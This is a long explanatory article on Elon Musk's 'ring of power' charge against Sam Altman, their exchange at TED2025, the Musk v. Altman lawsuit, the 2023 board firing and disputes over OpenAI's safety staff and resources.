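# Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the "ring of power" question at TED2025

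## How the ring of power became Musk's charge against Altman, 2015 to April 2025

On 11 April 2025, Chris Anderson interviewed Sam Altman on stage at the TED2025 conference in Vancouver and showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*. Anderson said Elon Musk thought the ring had corrupted Altman. The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* records Anderson adding that one could make the same allegation about Musk. Altman asked how he was doing, in Anderson's view, compared with other CEOs who had gained a lot of power, and what he had done that looked like corruption.

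Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, left in early 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Anderson heads TED, the organisation behind TED talks. OpenAI began as a charity that promised to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By the time of the interview, OpenAI had a large for-profit arm, which it wanted to turn into a more conventional company.

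### The Ring in Tolkien

In J.R.R. Tolkien's novel, published in 1954 and 1955, the dark lord Sauron makes the One Ring to dominate everyone else. It gives its bearer power over others but slowly takes hold of the bearer, through good intentions as readily as bad ones, so the wisest characters won't touch it. When the hobbit Frodo offers it to the wizard Gandalf, Gandalf refuses because the Ring would reach his heart through pity and "the desire of strength to do good". The elf ruler Galadriel admits that she has long wanted it, and foresees that she would replace the Dark Lord as a queen and that everyone would love her and despair. Boromir, whose city is at war with Sauron, thinks it mad to leave such a weapon unused, and eventually tries to take it from Frodo by force.

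In a draft letter of 1963, Tolkien wrote that Gandalf with the Ring would have been far worse than Sauron, because he would have stayed righteous and gone on running other people's lives for their own good.

So someone who says that a person holds the Ring need not think the person wants anything bad. Being sincere doesn't clear the person of suspicion. A decent record so far doesn't either, because the Ring can take decades to corrupt its holder. Bilbo, Frodo's elderly cousin, keeps it for sixty years and is still kind afterwards, though he can barely give it up. The image is therefore useful as a warning to anyone about to acquire power, but awkward as an accusation against a particular person, since it's hard to say what the accused could point to in reply.

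In the novel, the Ring also cannot be shared. When the wizard Saruman proposes that he and Gandalf use it together, Gandalf tells him that only one hand at a time can wield it. OpenAI's founders were betting that AI, unlike the Ring, could be shared.

### DeepMind as the ring-bearer

Musk's story of why OpenAI exists begins with Google, which bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014. He has said that he used to argue late into the night about AI safety with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. He repeated the story to a jury in Oakland in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In a 2025 deposition, he said he had feared "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI". According to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too*, the person he had in mind was Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

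Altman's reasoning was slightly different. He wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. This is quite close to Boromir's reasoning. A month later he suggested that a foundation should own the technology, and that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz should decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

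The Ring came up that November, when the founders were looking for a name. Greg Brockman, a software engineer who later became OpenAI's president, suggested "Axon", "AI Summer" and "Difference Engine" to Musk. Musk thought "Axon" sounded too much like Exxon. He was undecided about "Freemind" and also liked "Freeman", which reminded him of the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, according to the emails in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). In another email that month, which became Exhibit 12 at the trial, he told Altman he liked "Freemind" because it suggested AI that anyone could use. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes his description of the name as "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

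At this stage the "ring of power" image described a rival organisation, and the remedy was to share the power widely. Musk returned to the idea in February 2016, when he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave Brockman no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

Altman also wrote about dispersing power. In his draft of the launch announcement in December 2015, Musk wrote that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated", and in his rewrite Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In the hours before the launch, Musk sent Altman a line from the historian Lord Acton about liberty as the division of power. Altman replied with a trailer for the video game *Halo 3*. As Mother Jones points out, Acton's best-known remark, that power corrupts,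 doesn't appear in the court filings.

### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk did not oppose this. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reproduces notes of a conversation in which he said that a new entity sounded like the right move, provided the nonprofit survived in some form. OpenAI chose those notes to defend itself in court, but they are consistent with a text message from September 2017 in which Musk wanted to get going on an "OpenAI B Corp", a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

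The founders fell out over who would be in charge. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, summarized for him the concerns of Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. They could accept near-total control by Musk for two or three years if he put in enough time, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

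The talks continued anyway. A table of proposed shareholdings from September gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He imagined the board growing to twelve members, or more likely sixteen if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. With four of the sixteen seats he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. His answer to the worry about one-man rule was that his control would shrink as the board grew.

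Brockman and Sutskever were not convinced, and on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being CEO, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They expected him to hold on to control later, whatever he intended now. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave protected them. They disagreed, because once the company was close to AGI it would matter more than any individual in it. They said OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

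This is the same argument as in Tolkien's novel, without the Ring. It doesn't depend on Musk being a bad man, and his sincere intentions matter little to it.

In the same email, the two told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. They asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him, why his reasons for wanting it had changed, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. People who distrust Altman often quote this passage, and it is good evidence that two close colleagues doubted his motives six years before Musk said in public that Altman had the ring of power. But they also credited Altman with standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they were ready to let the matter drop, and called him a genuine counterbalance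 to Musk. They objected to a specific plan that would have put Musk in command, while their questions to Altman were about what he wanted.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left soon afterwards.

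In May 2026, Altman testified that Musk had wanted 90% of the equity. He also described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk saying "something like" he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe he should pass control to his children. Altman was a defendant, and he was paraphrasing a conversation from almost nine years earlier. The share table from September 2017 has a much lower figure, although Musk could have started at 90% and come down.

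### Musk's remark at the DealBook Summit

Musk publicly applied the image to Altman on 29 November 2023, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. OpenAI's board, which then included Sutskever, had fired Altman twelve days earlier, and Altman had returned within the week. Musk, who had recruited Sutskever to OpenAI and thought he had "a strong moral compass", wanted to know why the board had fired Altman. He said he had asked a lot of people and found nobody who knew.

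The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin then asked Musk what he thought of Altman. "I have mixed feelings about Sam," Musk said in Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023). He continued, "The ring of power can corrupt, and he has the ring of power," and then added, "So I don't know." He immediately returned to Sutskever's reasons for the firing and guessed that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous.

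Musk's claim here was fairly limited. He said that this kind of power can corrupt people and that Altman had it. He said he didn't know whether it had corrupted Altman, and he was asking for the fact that might settle that. At TED, Anderson gave a much stronger version, saying Musk "thought that you'd been corrupted by the Ring of Power". Anderson didn't say when or where Musk had made that claim. The DealBook remark is the most likely source, and if it was the source, Anderson changed "can corrupt" to "corrupted".

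Anderson was fair to Musk's opinion of Altman, which had become much harsher by then. In February 2025 Musk called Altman a swindler on X, and in his deposition later that year he said "Scam Altman" eight times. But a swindler means to deceive from the beginning, so this is a different complaint from being corrupted by Tolkien's Ring, which works on people who start out meaning well.

### The lawsuit and the bid

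Musk also raised his legal complaint at DealBook. He told Sorkin that OpenAI had gone from an open-source charity to a closed, for-profit corporation worth $90 billion, and asked, "Is this legal?" Three months later, on 29 February 2024, he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August.

The federal suit accused the defendants, who came to include OpenAI's investor Microsoft, of breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. The two stories about Altman's character both appear in it. The fraud claim alleges that OpenAI's leaders deceived Musk into funding a charity they did not intend to keep as one. The charitable trust claim is compatible with the founders having meant what they said in 2015 and changed once they could gain money and power. The jury did not decide between these versions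 because it found in 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* explains.

OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and had left when he couldn't run it. Within a week of the first suit, it published some of his old emails and said he was lashing out after failing to make OpenAI part of Tesla, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI also said he had donated less than $45 million, compared with the $1 billion commitment he had told the founders to announce.

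The 2017 negotiations are much stronger evidence that Musk would accept a for-profit OpenAI than the email of 20 November 2015 that OpenAI emphasizes. In that email he said that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit was "probably better", but in the email about "Freemind", written the same month, he asked for an independent, "pure play" charity. The negotiations also show how much of OpenAI he wanted to control.

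On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up that control in return for a stake in the new company, and a large outside offer made it harder to set a low price on that control. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. Musk's lawyers told the court on 12 February that he would withdraw the offer if the board preserved the charity's mission, and on 14 February the board unanimously rejected the offer. Court filings show that early that year Musk also asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of rival Meta, whether he was interested in "bidding on the Open AI IP".

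If control of OpenAI is the Ring, Musk was now trying to buy it from Altman, whom he had said it might corrupt. The bid may have been an attempt to rescue the charity, to slow down a competitor, to gain the control he had failed to get in 2017, or some combination of these.

On 4 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring immediately but offered an early trial. OpenAI countersued on 9 April, calling the $97.4 billion offer a sham and asking the court to stop Musk from making further attacks on the company. On 11 April, the day of Altman's interview in Vancouver, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting Musk, arguing that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit gave up control.

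## What Anderson and Altman said at TED on 11 April 2025

The interview closed the last day of the conference and lasted 47 minutes. Anderson brought up the Ring about 35 minutes in. By then he had asked Altman about copyright, OpenAI's safety work and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on the internet by themselves. When Altman said that Anderson was evidently not a big AI fan, Anderson replied that he used AI every day and was awed by it.

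Anderson had earlier questioned how much a good safety record mattered, a doubt the Ring also raises. He asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team, and why. Altman said he didn't know the exact number, that people had different views about AI safety, and that he would point to the company's track record. Anderson replied that the track record wasn't really the issue. He said the technology was growing exponentially more powerful, so what mattered was whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. Altman thought the record did matter, because a company learns to make AI safe by releasing it and correcting mistakes while the stakes are still low.

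Several transcripts of the interview sometimes disagree about who said what. Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics* names the speakers and marks the laughter and applause. Its wording agrees with a long passage that a viewer copied from TED's transcript into a blog post, *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*. Readwise's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks the Future of AI, Safety and Power* has the raw video captions, which don't name the speakers but are useful for checking the wording.

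### A question written by o1 pro

Anderson told Altman that he had asked o1 pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI then sold for $200 a month, for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. After two minutes, the model produced this: given that Altman was helping to create technology that could reshape the destiny of the species, "who granted you (or anyone) the moral authority to do that?" The output also included a question about how Altman was personally accountable if he was wrong.

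Altman said Anderson had been asking him versions of this for the last half hour, and asked, "What do you think?" The audience laughed and applauded. Anderson tried to move on to his own version of the question. Altman said, "But no answer?" and asked how Anderson would answer it, either in Altman's position or as an outsider. Anderson said he didn't know. The Singju Post's transcript makes "but no answer" part of Anderson's sentence, so a reader can't tell that Altman was pressing him.

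Anderson said he was puzzled by Altman and somewhat in awe of him. Anderson had heard two narratives about him. In one, Altman was a visionary who had built something astonishing with far fewer people than Google. In the other, he had moved from an open organisation to "the allure of building something super powerful", had lost key people, and could not be trusted. Anderson asked what Altman's core values were, and why they should give the world confidence that someone with so much power was entitled to it.

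Altman called himself "a nuanced character" and said that some of the praise and some of the criticism was probably true. He said OpenAI's goal was to make AGI safe and distribute it for the benefit of humanity. Its tactics had shifted, he said, because the founders hadn't expected to need a company and had since learned how much capital the work required. He accepted that OpenAI should release more of its models openly, and said that it had made mistakes but had "mostly done the thing we've set out to do". The viewer's blog post cites this answer as an example of how guarded Altman was, since Anderson had asked about his values and he replied with the company's goals.

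Altman didn't say who had given him the authority or who could hold him to account. The nonprofit's board was the obvious answer to the second part, but it would have been awkward to give after his firing and return in 2023 and with the restructuring planned.

### The Ring and the "other CEOs"

Anderson began, "You posted this," then corrected himself, "Well, OK, so here's the Ring of Power." He had probably expected a slide of Altman's post about his newborn son, which he came to a few minutes later. He introduced Musk as Altman's rival, "not your best friend at the moment", and relayed Musk's charge that the Ring had corrupted Altman. The audience laughed. Anderson added that, to be fair, the allegation could apply to Musk as well, and Altman said, "I might respond. I'm thinking about it."

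Anderson said, without pressing the charge itself, that everyone was wondering about technology CEOs as they got richer and more powerful: "can they handle it, or does it become irresistible?" He wondered whether power and wealth sometimes made it impossible to do the right thing, so that a person clung to the ring. Then he asked whether Altman ever felt that ring.

Altman replied by asking Anderson how he thought he was doing "relative to other CEOs" who had gained a lot of power and changed how they acted, or had "done a bunch of stuff in the world". The audience applauded. Altman didn't name Musk, but Anderson had just done so, and the audience almost certainly noticed the comparison.

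Anderson answered that Altman was not "a rude, angry person" who said aggressive things to others. Altman said that he sometimes did, and that it was his "single vice". Anderson said the way Altman conducted himself was impressive, but that some people asked whether this was the real Altman or whether there was "something else going on".

After the compliment, Altman returned to the slide, which he called "the Sauron Ring of Power or whatever that thing is", and said he would take the feedback. He asked Anderson for "something I have done where you think I've been corrupted by power".

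Anderson said that "some people say" the desire for wealth had corrupted Altman, because he was originally going to hold no equity and OpenAI's change to a for-profit model would make him "fabulously wealthy". Anderson immediately added that he didn't believe this was Altman's motive. He thought Altman wanted to build things that were "insanely cool". His own worry was that seeing competitors build the same technology might make it impossible to develop it at the right pace.

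That worry applies even to a chief executive who isn't corrupt. Someone with no desire for money or power could still move too fast because his rivals were moving fast, and replacing him with a better person might not help much. The worry also resembles Altman's own argument in 2015 for getting ahead of Google.

But Anderson didn't ask Altman to respond to either point. He said few people had ever had such potential, and asked what it felt like. "Shockingly, the same as before," Altman said. He said a person could get used to anything step by step. Jumping ten years forward to the present all at once would have been disorienting, but the monotony of daily life felt exactly the same. "You're the same person," Anderson said. Altman said he was sure he wasn't, in all sorts of ways, but he didn't feel any different.

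This is a plausible and probably honest account of how people adapt to success, but it's weak evidence on the charge. Someone whom power had changed gradually would also have got used to each step, and might feel just as unchanged.

### The button

Anderson turned to the post about Altman's son, in which Altman had written that he had never felt love like this. He asked whether Altman would press a red button on a box if doing so would probably give the boy "the most unbelievable life" but carried a 10% chance of destroying him.

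"In the literal case, no," Altman said. He didn't feel he was doing that with his work, either. He said having a child had changed how he wanted to spend his time, but he had already cared about not destroying the world: "I didn't need a kid for that part." The audience applauded.

The button question is in some ways better than the Ring question, because a person with excellent motives could still be wrong to press the button. Altman again answered by describing his feelings. Anderson didn't ask Altman what he thought the chance of disaster was, or how low it would have to be before he would accept it for other people's children.

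The analogy is unfair to Altman in one respect, because in it his son is safe if he leaves the box alone. Altman had said of AI earlier in the interview that "this is going to happen", and compared it to a discovery in physics that the world now knows about. If he's right, the risk would remain even if he refused to take part. Anderson then cited Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who had argued at the same conference that the belief in inevitability was itself dangerous, and asked whether the companies could agree to slow down. Altman said that they often delayed or withheld things for safety reasons, and that the people involved cared more than the idea of a "crazy race" suggested.

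Anderson then proposed a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits. Altman said he would attend, but was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted. He said AI could talk to everybody on Earth and learn their collective preferences, which he preferred to "small elite summits". This was the closest he came to answering o1 pro's question about moral authority. His answer implied that the authority would come from the public, through OpenAI's product. But OpenAI would still run the system that collected the public's views, and would decide what to do with them. Anderson objected that hundreds of millions of people don't necessarily see where the next step leads. Altman agreed, and said he hoped AI would help them be wiser.

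### Were Altman's questions fair?

Anderson had asked whether Altman felt the pull of power, and Altman first replied by comparing himself with his peers, but someone can be less corrupt than his peers and still be corrupt. The peers he picked were also an easy standard to meet, because he described them as people who had changed how they acted after gaining power. The comparison also doesn't fit Tolkien's story well, because the wise characters in it don't claim that they would bear the ring better than the others.

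In Altman's defence, Anderson had introduced the comparison himself when he said the charge might fit Musk and asked about technology CEOs in general. If somebody is going to run a leading AI company anyway, it makes sense to compare the candidates. The comparison could be a reason to prefer Altman to Musk, but it doesn't show whether anyone should have that much power.

The second question is easier to defend. Anderson had passed on a serious accusation from a competitor who was suing Altman, put it more strongly than Musk did at DealBook, and given no example. People who accuse someone of corruption should be able to say what he did. Altman also took a risk by asking, since he couldn't know how Anderson would answer in front of a live audience.

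But Altman's request for an example was less generous than it sounded. It was the third time in a few minutes that he had answered a question with a question, and Anderson had asked what having power felt like, which only Altman could report. Altman also knew far more about OpenAI than Anderson did, and had said very little when Anderson asked why safety staff had left. With about ten minutes remaining, Anderson was in a poor position to argue a detailed case against his guest.

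Anderson could also have repeated his earlier objection that a track record isn't the issue when power is growing so quickly. But that argument is broader than Musk's charge. If nothing Altman has done could count in his favour, the complaint applies to anyone in his job, and the discussion should be about how much power the job carries and who can remove the person who holds it.

I'd call the second question fair on balance, were it not for the silence that followed it.

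Anderson gave his example, withdrew most of it and moved on, so Altman never had to explain why the for-profit change wasn't corruption, and he didn't volunteer to. His earlier remark about capital explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not why the nonprofit should give up control.

Quoted on its own, Altman's line about other CEOs sounds as if his whole defence was that he was better than Musk. The short quotation leaves out that he asked for an example, which counts in his favour, and that he didn't address the one Anderson gave, which counts against him.

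### Release and reactions

TED put the video online. It runs 47 minutes and 29 seconds, according to TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist. The podcast version, TED Talks Daily's *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025), followed on 15 April. Its description mentions "questions of safety, power and moral authority", but not Musk or the Ring.

The first news reports were mostly about growth. Anderson had revealed on stage that Altman told him something had doubled in just a few weeks, though Anderson wasn't sure whether it was users or computing power. Altman protested that he had said this privately. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’*, led with the user numbers and then covered copyright. Investing.com's *Sam Altman faces scrutiny at TED amid surging user growth* (2025) described a tense exchange about safety and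 openness. Neither report mentions the Ring.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, called the interview "very good" but complained that other coverage had almost entirely avoided the Ring passage. He saw Altman's request for an example as a power move and responded with his own list of examples. He also thought Anderson had chosen the most obvious example and then softened it.

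Mowshowitz's complaint holds for those two reports, but VentureBeat's *Sam Altman at TED 2025* (2025) is a partial exception. It came out the week after the interview, possibly after he wrote, and has a section on the "Ring of Power" accusations that Anderson raised. However, it gives the wrong idea of Altman's response. It replaces both of his questions with a defence of OpenAI's changing tactics that he gave before the Ring came up, and it attributes Anderson's line "You're the same person" to Altman.

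NPR rebroadcast part of the interview on 19 December 2025. New England Public Media's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios* (2025) introduces the segment as Altman's case that the rewards of AI outweigh its risks. Alvin Wang Graylin, an engineer who has worked in the United States and China, was another guest in the same episode, TED Radio Hour's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025). Graylin said he had heard Altman describe deciding how to distribute AI as his own responsibility, and asked "who gave him that right", a question similar to the one o1 pro had generated in April.

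## The evidence on Altman's use of power, and his replies

On stage, Anderson offered Altman one example of corruption, then partly withdrew it. Within days, Mowshowitz published a list of eight examples: OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure, what the nonprofit would lose by it, the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023, the departure of senior staff who worried about AI safety, Altman's growing silence about catastrophic risks, his reversal on regulation, hurried safety testing, and his claim that AGI will arrive without changing people's lives much.

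Several of these are complaints about OpenAI's policies, and a chief executive can choose bad policies without being corrupt. Altman's conduct would be evidence of corruption if it got worse as his power grew, if he used that power for his own benefit, or if he removed the people and rules that could stop him.

Research on power also bears on Altman's remark that he didn't feel any different. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran an experiment in which students who had written about having power decided how much to take from a shared pool. Power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. The psychologists traced the difference to whether people noticed that a choice had a moral side. Someone who has stopped noticing won't feel that anything has changed,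 which suggests looking at what Altman did. But writing an essay about power is very different from running OpenAI, and since the effect goes both ways, the study gives no reason to presume that Altman got worse.

### Money and the nonprofit

Anderson's example was the fortune that Altman stood to make from the restructuring, but Altman has not made it so far. After press reports of a huge stake, he told staff in September 2024 that there were no plans to give him one, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he had no equity and a salary of about $76,000, at a company where stock awards had averaged $1.5 million per employee the year before. In October he still had no equity and explained why to *Vanity Fair*, saying that if the share price dropped after a listing, "then it falls",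 according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). Brockman, by contrast, revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (AP, 2026).

Altman's other investments are a more serious worry. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report on how these investments overlap with OpenAI's decisions. For example, Altman was a large shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's data in May 2024. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer led the deal and that its independent directors approved it. This is a normal way to handle a conflict of interest, but it only works if the directors really are independent of Altman.

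Mowshowitz's harsher accusation was that Altman was taking most of the nonprofit's assets. When he wrote, OpenAI still planned for the nonprofit to give up control. It dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, less than a month after the TED interview, and completed a different restructuring in October, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also kept special governance rights. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) argue in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the Foundation controls the company "in form", but that OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

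The Foundation is certainly rich. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its holdings at the end of 2025 and puts its grants for that year at about $41 million. It is harder to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price in the restructuring. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that went to the nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be as lucrative as OpenAI hoped, the nonprofit would eventually have been entitled to most of the money. Investors' returns are no longer capped. OpenAI says it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and a quarter of a company that can raise money may well be worth more than a claim on the profits above the cap in one that can't.

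In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* on a dispute over the creation of OpenAI's capped-profit company. Mowshowitz quotes their investigation of Altman at length in *OpenAI #16*. Holden Karnofsky, then a board member, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining.

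### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken the law by turning the charity into a business. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

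The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline on the verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) points out. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before certain cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three claims. This argument could succeed whether or not OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, and the court did not decide whether they had.

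Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the verdict would set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also wrote that nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The jury made no such finding, and the accusation fits Brockman, with his $30 billion, much better than Altman, who has no equity. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to stick to a narrow legal point, so even a win for Musk would probably not settle the merits. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

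### The board that couldn't fire him

Altman testified at the trial that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". OpenAI's main safeguard against this was a nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive, a power Altman used to say was important. The board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival, according to the *New Yorker* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

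The board used this power in November 2023, saying publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever had sent other board members about seventy pages of internal messages and notes, and he testified in 2026 that he had gathered evidence of a pattern of deception. Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive evidence in his memos, but they describe many smaller allegations, including that Altman had offered the same job to two people and misled colleagues about safety requirements.

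About 700 employees, nearly the whole company, threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

Altman has said he was ready to accept the firing until others fought it, but the *New Yorker* account makes him look more active. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. According to Quartz, he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" at the trial and said he had been watching his work "about to be destroyed". He also said the board had given him little explanation. The board gave the public little explanation too, which helps explain why the staff took his side. Employees also had a lot of money at stake, because a planned share sale depended on OpenAI surviving.

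This is the best example on Mowshowitz's list, because it matters even if Altman behaved well throughout. The people with the legal power to remove him tried to do so and had to leave themselves. Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board now also sits on the company's board, so the Foundation seems unlikely to overrule the company in a similar crisis.

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI said in a short public summary that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down but that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm produced no written report. Altman told *The New Yorker* he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review. Someone with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some board members said that doubts about the review could require another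 investigation.

When he became chief executive years earlier, Altman had also privately agreed to step down if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. Brockman called this "purely altruistic" and said that Altman had insisted on it. The agreement limited Altman's power, but it gave two colleagues he had chosen a role that belonged to the board. The board learned of it only later and was somewhat alarmed.

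Mowshowitz left out an example that arguably looks more like ordinary abuse of power than most of his eight. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. When this became public, Altman said he was embarrassed and that he hadn't known about the threat to equity but should have. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. One of the twelve former employees who backed Musk's case in April 2025 told the court that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

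### Safety promises and safety staff

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

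Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic.

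The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, and its total supply was growing quickly. But even if the total had tripled, the promised amount would have been nearly 7% of the new total, still several times what the team reportedly received. Leike told the magazine that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". People decided where to work partly because of the pledge, so failing to meet it was more serious than missing an internal target.

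An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the alignment team still exists, is among the company's largest and best supplied with computing power, and does the same kind of work as the old one. Mowshowitz accepts that the work is useful but doesn't think it is a serious plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Altman answered *The New Yorker* more vaguely, saying that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

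Murati gave the most specific sworn evidence against Altman. In video testimony in May 2026, she said he had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she also testified that he had not always been honest with her, had undermined her, and had set executives against each other. Murati had direct knowledge of the conversation, but she was giving her own judgement on whether Altman knew his statement was false. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab.

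When Altman testified the following week, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so," and then changed his answer to yes.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Altman had in effect purged OpenAI of his enemies, although most of those people had resigned. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI did fire three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates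 AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's messages about the firings have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly. It's hard to judge between the accounts without seeing what the researchers sent to METR, and Altman's part in the decision is unclear.

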